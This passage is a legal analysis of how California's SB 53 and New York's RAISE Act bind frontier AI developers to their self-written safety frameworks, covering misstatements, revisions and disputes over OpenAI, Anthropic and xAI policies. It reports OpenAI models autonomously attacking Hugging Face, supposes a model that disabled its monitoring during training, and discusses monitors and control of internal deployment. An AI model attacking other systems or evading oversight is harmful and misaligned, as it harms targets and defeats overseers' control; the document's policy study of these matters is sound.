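Using a technical term can turn a vague claim into a verifiable one. Investors sued General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise, after a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Executives had called the cars "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy". In March 2025, a federal court in Michigan ruled that investors could sue over "Level 4", because an engineering standard defines that term, but not over "fully driverless", because they would have understood it to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. Pao and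 colleagues conclude that a company that uses a recognised standard's terminology has to meet the standard.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require each large developer's framework to define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that claims a model is "below our biological-weapons threshold" has made a verifiable statement, even though it wrote the threshold itself. A vague or badly drafted threshold would make the statement harder to disprove.

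Some statements mix puffery and fact. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the company's AI agents carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the attorney general's allegation that OpenAI assured the public its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight. "Strict" is close to puffery, but a court could check whether oversight was constant. The state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, and no court has tested the allegations. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it has been open about the incident and that the state has singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

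### The good-faith exemption

A statement is exempt from the misstatement clause only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable, because the California Legislature joined the two requirements with "and" and New York copied its wording. An executive who sincerely tells reporters that a model is harmless without having read the test results acts in good faith, but her statement is not reasonable. If the published tests seem to support her claim but she privately knows they were faulty, an outsider could reasonably make the same statement, but she does not make it in good faith.

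Neither law specifies whose good faith matters. Someone writing a system card may honestly rely on a report that a colleague knows is false. The developer would argue that only the writer's belief counts. The state would reply that the developer made the statement and that the colleague's knowledge counts as the company's. If the developer won, it could protect itself by keeping bad news from the people who write its public statements.

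Despite the exemption, neither AI law requires the state to prove intent or recklessness, now that New York has dropped the word "knowingly" from its ban. The state can therefore win against a developer that was merely careless. Under Rule 10b-5, by contrast, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless. The AI laws are still more lenient than the provision in *Omnicare*, under which a company that issues shares can be liable for an honest and reasonable mistake of fact.

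The developer probably has to prove that it qualifies for the exemption. Courts generally put the burden of proof on the party claiming an exception to a statute, and California's Evidence Code makes each party prove the facts essential to its own claim or defence. The exemption and the ban are in separate paragraphs, which suggests that the exemption is a defence. The developer also has the best evidence of what its staff believed and why.

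There is some support for the opposite view. The September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, written after legislators added the exemption, refers in one place to "exempting" good-faith and reasonable statements, but elsewhere says that a materially false or misleading statement "does not include" them. If good faith and reasonableness are part of the definition, the attorney general would have to prove that at least one was missing. The enacted text is closer to the first description, but a court worried about penalising speech might prefer the second.

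The exemption may also be narrower than it looks, because it applies only to the subdivision that contains the ban. If the summary of test results in a transparency report contains an honest and reasonable mistake, the state could not sue under the misstatement clause. But it could argue that an inaccurate summary does not count as a summary of the results, and that the developer therefore owes the separate penalty for a noncompliant report. A court might well reject this argument, because accepting it would leave the exemption with little effect on transparency reports, where many statements about risk appear.

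### Four sample statements

The statements and facts in this table are invented. The estimates of liability are the author's analysis and assume that a large frontier developer made each statement in a system card and that the state can prove the facts.

| Statement | What the developer knew | Liability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model scored below our biological-weapons threshold in every test." | It scored above the threshold in one test, and staff had told the managers who approved the card. | Very likely | The claim is specific and false, and the developer did not make it in good faith. |
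| "The model could attempt to evade our monitoring." | The model had already disabled monitoring during training. | Likely | The warning is a half-truth, but a court would have to accept reasoning like the Ninth Circuit's. |
| "We believe the risk of catastrophe is low." | Six of seven evaluators agreed, after all the tests in the framework. The card does not mention the seventh. | Unlikely | The opinion was sincere and had a reasonable basis. |
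| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." | The developer had recently cut its safety budget. | Very unlikely | The claim is too vague to test. |

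## What does a self-written framework commit a developer to?

A frontier AI framework binds a large developer to whatever the developer wrote in it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act list ten topics the framework must address, but neither law specifies what a developer has to promise on any of them.

### Ten topics, no required answers

The ten topics are the same in both states. For each one, the table gives two invented answers, one detailed and one with about as little detail as a cautious lawyer could include.

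| Topic | Thin answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| National, international and industry standards | "We consider relevant standards." | "We follow the standard in Annex A and list every departure from it." |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | "We assess whether our models could be dangerous." | "A model crosses our biological threshold if it scores above 60% on the test in Annex B." |
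| Mitigations | "We apply the mitigations we consider appropriate." | "Above the threshold, we release a model only if its filter blocks 99% of the requests in Annex C." |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | "Senior staff consider safety before major decisions." | "The safety committee votes before each release and records its reasons." |
| Outside evaluators | "We work with third parties where useful." | "Two outside laboratories test each model for at least six weeks." |
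| Updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed substantially | "We review this text yearly and judge changes to models case by case." | "A rise of ten points on any Annex B test counts as a substantial change." |
| Security of unreleased model weights | "We use strong security practices." | "Two employees must approve every access to the weights." |
| Critical safety incidents | "We investigate incidents and report them as the law requires." | "An on-call team starts work within four hours of an alert." |
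| Internal governance | "Management oversees this framework." | "A named officer reports every breach to the board each quarter." |
| Risk from internal use, including models that evade oversight | "We monitor internal use as appropriate." | "Software checks each action a model takes on our systems and blocks any it flags." |

A developer could publish either column, because neither law sets a risk threshold, requires a particular test or obliges anyone to hold back a model. A developer must describe its approach to outside evaluators but isn't clearly required to use any, since a company that wrote "We do not use outside evaluators, because we cannot share our models securely" would have described its approach.

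Detail does not make a framework safe, either. Both laws would allow a company to describe at length how it tests every model for the ability to help make a nerve agent, and then say that it responds to a bad result by adding a warning to the product page.

The framework must, however, cover catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, with thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, concentrates on "severe harm," which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a developer used that definition in its legal framework, an attorney general could argue that the framework left out every incident between the two levels.

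A developer may also have to disclose where it departs from recognized standards. The law firm Steptoe, in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, tells developers that depart from global standards and industry best practices to report publicly how they fall short. SB 53 requires a developer to describe only how it approaches "incorporating" standards, but a developer that ignored them all could hardly describe its approach truthfully without admitting it.

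### "Approaches" and "handles in detail"

New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. New York otherwise copied California's text closely, so a court there would probably treat the change as deliberate.

California's word "approach" can cover a decision to rely on one's own judgment, so "We apply the mitigations we consider appropriate" describes an approach, though poorly. New York's word "handle" means doing something about a problem, which points to existing practice. A developer with no procedure for stopping a model from evading its monitors could write in California that it is studying the question, but in New York it would have to describe in detail how it handles a risk that it does not yet handle.

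Most large developers will probably publish one framework for both states, written to satisfy New York. California can then enforce the extra detail meant for New York, because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it published, including anything it wrote only to satisfy another state.

### Could a state reject a thin framework?

Both attorneys general can seek a penalty from a developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, and they could argue that a framework written like the thin column in the table is not compliant. Their best argument is that both laws define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A protocol is a procedure that someone can follow, and "Management oversees this framework" does not describe one.

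New York's attorney general could also cite the legislature's findings against a thin framework. In the bill published by the New York State Senate, legislators found that not all developers were providing "consistent and sufficient" information and called for "standardized, and objective" disclosures. But findings only help a court interpret the act's duties, which set no standard format or minimum length. The findings also mention developers "taking due care", though no section of the act makes that a duty.

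A developer would reply that the legislature chose to leave the framework's content open. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 in September 2025 as taking "a very light-touch approach". The developer could add that a state should not fine a company for omitting a level of detail that no statute or regulation specifies.

California would probably win only against an answer that repeats the topic without describing any practices, such as "We take the security of model weights seriously." New York would have a better chance against most of the answers in the thin column, and its AI office might use its rulemaking power to define "in detail." But the penalty sections in both states provide only for monetary penalties, so a company that lost could pay and publish a slightly fuller text. The court would also decide only whether the company had described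 its practices, however weak they were.

One argument for letting developers decide what their frameworks contain is that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, cites this argument from the policy writer Dean Ball in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She agrees that legislators should not write technical standards but thinks the companies shouldn't either. Her model is financial accounting, in which an expert private board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it, but no such body exists for AI.

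### Why detail creates more liability

A developer that publishes a thin framework runs a modest risk of one penalty, for publishing a noncompliant document. A detailed framework almost removes that risk but adds specific promises that the developer could break. A company that published the table's thin column would have to do something extraordinary to violate it, while a company that published the detailed column would be in breach if one laboratory finished its tests after five weeks.

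Gallagher's account of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how easily an outsider can check a precise promise. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. If it had been, and if that text had been xAI's legal framework, the attorney general would have needed little more than the framework and the score to make a case. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit.

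Google's promise has a looser trigger. Its Frontier Safety Framework commits it to new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, and the new version scored 84.6% on a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that Google had also run additional ones. To prove a breach, a state would have to show that the increase was "material", which looks easy, and that the additional evaluations did not satisfy the promise, which would require Google's internal records.

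A developer with a thin framework also has less to put in its transparency reports. If it promised few assessments, it has few to summarise, and it makes fewer claims about its compliance that could prove false.

Precise promises can also distort the judgments that trigger them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, is quoted by Gallagher as saying that its strict commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. But a developer that must stop work if a model crosses a threshold has a strong incentive to find the model just below it, and a penalty for breaking the framework adds to that incentive.

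### What binds after publication

The adherence duty makes a voluntary promise legally binding once the developer puts it in its framework. How much of the framework a court could enforce depends on the wording, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains several kinds of wording.

Some of the promises in OpenAI's framework are definite. For example, if a model reaches "Critical", the higher of the framework's two danger levels, in cybersecurity, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A court that found a model had reached that level could check whether OpenAI had stopped.

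Other promises depend on the company's judgment. A model at the lower level, "High", must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A court could find out whether the group made the assessment, but it would have much more trouble deciding that the remaining risk was too large, especially if the group had concluded otherwise.

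The framework also leaves OpenAI a good deal of freedom. Leadership may decide without the advisory group, so bypassing the group would not break the framework. OpenAI warns readers not to treat the examples of safeguards in the appendix as a definitive checklist. The company would also comply with its framework if it lowered its safeguards after a rival released a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that it announced the change, judged that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stayed more protective than the rival.

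### Separate legal and voluntary documents

A developer can also limit its liability by putting its more ambitious promises in a different document. Anthropic did this when it published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to detail its plans for the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic said its older Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy", even where it goes beyond or differs from what regulators require.

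The compliance framework sets out tiers of capability and, in Anthropic's words, "explains our approach to mitigations". Gallagher, a critic, calls it significantly thinner than the voluntary policy and says it attaches no binding mitigations to the tiers. She thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the company designed the document to be easy to comply with. The structure she describes fits California law, which requires only an approach.

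OpenAI made a similar division on 28 May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and identified it as the company's frontier AI framework under California's law. The new document uses the statute's definition of catastrophic risk and overlaps in places with the Preparedness Framework. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". SB 53 now makes a promise in the Preparedness Framework enforceable mainly to the extent that the new document repeats or adopts it.

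Google, Meta and xAI each publish a safety policy, called the Frontier Safety Framework, the Frontier AI Framework and the Risk Management Framework respectively. To enforce one of these policies, a state would first have to show that the company published it as the framework the law requires, or that the required framework incorporates it.

The duty to follow a compliance framework does not cover voluntary promises made only in a separate policy. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review of those reports. If Anthropic skipped an external review, the state could seek a penalty only if the compliance framework had also promised one. Anthropic would not have to disclose the lapse in a transparency report either, because that report covers steps taken under the compliance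 framework.

A developer can still be punished for lying about its voluntary policy. If Anthropic falsely announced that outside reviewers had examined a risk report, it would be making a false statement about its management of catastrophic risk, which the misstatement clause covers no matter which document promised the review. These statutes are often described as laws against lying, which is accurate for voluntary commitments.

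An attorney general might try to close the gap by arguing that a company's voluntary policy is also a frontier AI framework. The Responsible Scaling Policy easily fits the statutory definition, because it documents protocols for managing catastrophic risk and the definition does not depend on the document's name. The developer would answer that both laws refer to "a" framework and to the developer's "own" framework, which suggests a single text that the developer designates. A court would probably agree with the developer, partly because companies would soon stop publishing aspirational goals if they risked $1 million for each one they missed.

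Anthropic said in its December post that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly". That is true of commitments in a company's legal framework. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its voluntary policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It did so openly, but not because of SB 53.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 concerned the meaning of a few lines in a table. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect and before the company had a separate legal framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) classed the model as High in cybersecurity, a level that none of the company's earlier launches had reached. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence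 that the model was that capable, but it could not rule it out and treated the model as High as a precaution.

For a model at that level, the Preparedness Framework requires security controls, safeguards against misuse by outsiders, and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported on 10 February that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place and had therefore broken a commitment that SB 53 made binding.

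OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any model classed as High in cybersecurity needed these safeguards. It said it had meant that they were necessary only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

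Four passages of the Preparedness Framework bear on the question.

| Passage | Which side it helps |
|---|---|
| The column of required safeguards lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment and does not mention autonomy. | The Midas Project |
| The neighbouring column, on risks, says that "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to bypass technical safeguards could undermine OpenAI's control of other risks. | OpenAI |
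| A separate table gives the planned response to long-range autonomy: a misalignment safeguards report for any model that is High or Critical in a tracked category. | OpenAI, because the report appears there as a response to autonomy |
| An appendix lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that can show a model's misalignment safeguards are sufficient. | The Midas Project |

The Midas Project has the better reading, though OpenAI's is arguable. In the framework, the phrase "in conjunction with" explains one of the dangers and is not attached to the requirement. The appendix is harder for OpenAI to explain. It allows the company to satisfy the requirement by proving that a model lacks autonomy, which would make little sense if the requirement applied only to autonomous models. That proof would consist of evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously, but OpenAI acknowledged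 in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

Outside readers mostly agreed with the Midas Project's reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online analysis of the 2025 text, had said in its summary only that a High cyber rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

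If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have difficulty showing that it had complied. It had been monitoring its internal use of Codex, but only by reviewing the model's actions after the fact, and it wrote that this was not adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. OpenAI might still argue that the framework requires the safeguards only for a model that actually reaches the High level, and that it had only *treated* this model as High.

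On OpenAI's reading, the case would depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's proxy tests and its Safety Advisory Group indicated that it did not, and the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one outside benchmark. But OpenAI also reported in the system card that the model's performance in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project said that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. The state would have to prove that the model more likely than not had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI itself had no reliable way to measure.

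California's attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty case over the release appears to have followed. OpenAI later applied its safeguards for High cyber capability to another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose system card again has a section on misalignment and internal deployment.

The question returned in July 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, reportedly working on their own for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, asking where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex. But it made the company's February explanation harder to rely on for the models involved.

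Critics also argued that the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which the framework required OpenAI to halt development. Johnston thought a plain reading supported this but saw room for dispute, because the threshold refers to previously unknown exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones in the attack might not qualify. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the threshold, and said it would publish a technical report after a review. By then Nolan was describing the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, although in February OpenAI's critics had treated it as binding and the company had reportedly defended itself by disputing what it meant.

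### Who decides what an ambiguous framework means?

Before a model's release, the developer interprets its own framework. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group settles doubts about whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model, and the company's leadership makes the final decision on safeguards. Neither California nor New York has an agency that approves a developer's interpretation in advance, and Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle a dispute over interpretation before a model is released.

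If the attorney general sued after the release, a judge would decide what the framework meant. Neither law specifies how to interpret a framework or directs courts to defer to the company that wrote it. Courts usually ask what words would mean to a reasonable reader, though the developer would argue that it knows best what it meant. An intention that a company announces only when it releases the model in question is weak evidence of what the text meant beforehand. Internal records showing that OpenAI had applied the autonomy condition to earlier decisions would be stronger evidence.

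A court that cannot otherwise resolve an ambiguity in a contract reads the term against the party that drafted it. A framework is not a contract, and nobody negotiated it with OpenAI, but the reason for the rule applies with more force here because the developer had complete control over the wording. A developer might reply that courts should read unclear duties narrowly before imposing penalties, since people deserve fair warning of what the law forbids. But that principle protects people from vague rules written by the government. A company that wrote the rule can't easily say that it had no warning, and it could have clarified the text before the release.

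Reading every ambiguity against the developer, however, would encourage companies to reserve discretion in every sentence, and the thin column in the table contains almost nothing ambiguous enough to hold against them. A court could avoid some of this by giving words their ordinary meaning and reading them against the developer only when two readings are about equally good.

Ambiguity also helps a developer less under the misstatement clause. A published framework is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, and OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording could give readers an impression it did not intend. If that impression was material, the statement was arguably misleading by the company's own account. The good-faith exemption would probably cover an honest drafting error, but a company would have more difficulty claiming it if it had noticed the error, left the misleading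 version on its website, and put the correction in a technical document about a single model.

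## Can a developer escape liability by rewriting its framework?

A large developer can change its framework at any time, and after the change it no longer has to keep the promises it removed, but a rewrite does not excuse earlier breaches. The hard cases arise in the weeks between a developer's decision to change a promise and its public announcement of the change.

### The revision rule

A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Public.Law's copy of California's section 22757.12 and the New York State Senate's bill text use the same wording. The annual review adds little, because it requires a developer to update its framework only "as appropriate".

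The developer can rewrite its framework without either state's approval and without warning anyone beforehand. Neither law sets minimum content for the justification or requires the reason to be good. "A competitor released a similar model without this safeguard" would be enough. "We have updated our framework to reflect our current approach" probably would not, because it gives no reason, and the state could seek a penalty for a noncompliant document.

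The developer also makes the first decision about whether a change is material, a word that neither law defines here. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy shows how hard this can be to decide. Version 3.0 had a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 adopted the first meaning, and Anthropic (2026) called the update minor in its public log of the policy's versions. But the first meaning probably makes the threshold harder to reach, because progress also depends on computing power, and researchers could become twice as productive well before the pace of progress doubled. If the policy had been the framework required by law, an attorney general could have argued that the change was material.

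Neither law requires a developer to keep the old version online or to mark what it changed. Anthropic does both for its voluntary policy, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or meaningfully altered. If a developer kept no such archive, readers would have to find the old text themselves.

### A weakened safeguard, day by day

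Suppose a developer promises in its published framework, "We release a model only if its filter blocks 99% of the dangerous requests in our test." On day 0, its safety committee adopts a written revision that lowers the figure to 90%. On day 1, the company releases a model whose filter blocks 93%. On day 30, it publishes the new framework with a justification. The company has met the publication deadline, but whether the release was lawful depends on which version governed on day 1, and neither law directly specifies that.

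The developer would argue that the revision took effect on day 0. Both laws require it to publish "the modified" framework within 30 days, which implies that modification comes before publication. Both define a framework as "documented" protocols, and neither definition requires publication. The penalty is for failing to comply with the developer's "own" framework, so the developer would say that by day 1 its own documented limit was 90%.

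The attorney general would rely on the sentence that creates the duty, which requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. All four verbs have the same object, so the framework a company must follow is the one it has published. On this reading, the 30 days give the company time to finish its paperwork, and a company that wants a change to take effect sooner can publish it immediately. The state could also argue that, under the developer's reading, the public would spend a month relying on a promise that no longer bound anyone, and a company caught breaking its framework could claim that it had privately revised it the week before.

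The wording of the revision rule favours the developer, though the state has the stronger argument from the laws' purpose of informing the public. A court would probably hesitate to penalise a company for using a period the statute allows, provided the company could produce a dated and properly approved text from day 0. A company with nothing in writing would be in a much worse position, because an undocumented decision is not a framework under either statute's definition.

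The old framework might settle the matter, since both laws require a framework to describe how the developer updates it. If the update process includes a board vote or advance publication, a developer that skipped that step has violated the old framework, even if the new one would have allowed the release. OpenAI's legal framework commits the company to present material updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". It does not require their approval or specify when an update takes effect, and it repeats the 30-day period for publication.

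Anthropic's voluntary policy has a stricter procedure for changes. The board must approve any change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, and Anthropic must publish the new version on or before its effective date. A developer that put the same publication rule in its legally required framework would remove the doubt about day 1.

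The misstatement clause applies on day 1 whichever version of the framework governs. The company has to publish a transparency report with the release. If it writes "We released this model in compliance with our frontier AI framework", readers who look up the framework will find the 99% promise. Even if the sentence is literally true under the new text, it is probably misleading, and the company would struggle to claim good faith when it knew its website was out of date.

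The old framework, still on the website, is a weaker basis for a claim. It was true when the company published it, and the company would argue that leaving a page online is not "making" a statement. A court would probably agree for the 30-day statutory period, since otherwise any developer that used the period would automatically violate another part of the same section.

| What the developer does | Adherence duty | Misstatement clause |
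|---|---|---|
| Releases the model before adopting the revision | Breach of the 99% promise | Breach if it claims to have complied |
| Releases the model on day 1 and reports that it complied with its framework | Breach only if the published version still governs | Probable breach |
| Releases the model on day 1 and reports both the 93% result and the new limit | Breach only if the published version still governs | No breach |
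| Tells a reporter on day 15 that it still requires 99% | No further breach | Breach, unless the speaker's mistake was honest and reasonable and the company can rely on that |
| Publishes the new text on day 30 with an invented reason | No further breach | Breach if the invention is material |

If the company published nothing by the deadline, it would also owe a penalty for failing to publish a required document. The state could win that claim without establishing which version of the framework governed.

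### Anthropic's revisions

In the best-known framework revision of 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

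Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable "highly capable" model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay until it has matched its competitors' overall precautions if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It has promised no delay if it is level with a rival that takes few precautions, which is when a pause would hurt it most.

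Anthropic gave several reasons. In the policy, it described a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the hardest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

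This policy is separate from Anthropic's legal framework, so the duty to follow that framework did not cover the old pledge, and the 30-day rule did not cover the pledge's removal. Even if the policy had been the legal framework, SB 53 would not have stopped the change, because Anthropic published the new text, a change log and its reasons together, which is more than the statute requires.

Anthropic then made smaller revisions to the policy. Version 3.1, on 2 April, stated that the company remains free to pause when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2, on 29 April, tightened the rules by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve its choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, on 26 May, changed the threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, previously defined as significant help to groups such as "moderately resourced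 expert-backed teams". Anthropic said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern".

Anthropic's legal framework has probably changed too. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) was listing harmful manipulation among the framework's subjects. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement did not list it, though that list may have been incomplete. The addition would have little effect under SB 53, because manipulation is not among the kinds of conduct that make a risk catastrophic.

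### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI changed its legal position in May 2026 by publishing the Frontier Governance Framework. If the Preparedness Framework had been its legal framework since January, as critics assumed in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the new document replaced it on 28 May. Its Tier 3 cybersecurity level is nearly the same as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, but it omits the promise to halt development at that level. Instead, a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use".

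OpenAI did not describe this as a modification, and its announcement said the new document applied relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory obligations. An attorney general could argue that OpenAI had weakened its legal framework and owed the public a justification for each promise it left out. OpenAI would reply that it had kept the Preparedness Framework in full and had explained why it wanted a separate document. This dispute matters little for releases after May, because the state would have to enforce the new text either way.

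In August, OpenAI tightened its practices without first rewriting either framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs. It now required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra used tools for any purpose. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also required stronger isolation from the internet, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of research workloads remained paused until they met the new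 standard.

OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to include these safeguards, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported this as a rewrite. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI still used the existing framework to place Astra at the Critical level. It published an overview of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November, but no revised framework appears to have come out by then. The last full revision was in April 2025, when OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its aim was "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

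A developer can tighten its practices before updating its framework, because doing more than the framework requires does not breach it, but loosening them first is a breach. OpenAI's legal framework, however, commits it to keep that document "up to date with OpenAI's policies and procedures" on SB 53. If the August changes altered those procedures, leaving the legal framework unchanged for long could break that promise, though the promise has no deadline.

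A developer can also avoid the revision rule by writing exceptions into its framework from the start, like the Preparedness Framework's clause about less careful rivals. A company that relied on such an exception in its legally required framework would be following the framework as written, so it would have no modification to justify.

### What a rewrite cannot do

A rewrite does not cure an earlier breach, because both laws penalize the failure to comply and neither lets a developer amend its framework retroactively. In October 2024, before SB 53 existed, Anthropic changed a requirement it had missed. It disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its policy's three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months in the same update. It said the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

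If that policy had been a legal framework, the three-day delay would still have been a violation. Anthropic could have argued that the violation was not severe because the old deadline served little purpose, and a court might well have set a very small penalty. But rewriting a rule just after breaking it also gives the state evidence that the company understood the rule and knew it had broken it.

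The justification also creates a risk, because it is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer says it removed a test because "new research showed the test was unreliable", when no such research existed and executives wanted an earlier release. The state could sue under the misstatement clause even though removing the test was lawful. A company can avoid this by openly giving its commercial reason. Mentioning the science but leaving out the competitive pressure is more dangerous, because it may be a half-truth. Anthropic's published explanation in February covered both the science and the competitive pressure.

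The developer must also publish the new text "clearly and conspicuously", and such changes were not always easy to find before SB 53. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May that the company's web page of past versions did not explicitly highlight the change, although a marked-up PDF linked from the page discussed it. Under SB 53, an attorney general could argue that a justification found only in such a file was not conspicuous. Even so, publication lets critics object only after the company has decided, and with a 30-day delay the model may already be on sale.

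### Should developers be free to revise?

One reason to let developers revise their frameworks freely is that the science changes quickly. Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to use 1% of a model's computing power to draw out the model's abilities, and to test early enough to leave a sixfold margin before a dangerous threshold. By October 2024 it had dropped both figures because its methods could not predict the margin confidently. It later supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A state agency that had to approve each change would need to keep up with this work, and it could delay changes that strengthen a framework as well as those that weaken it.

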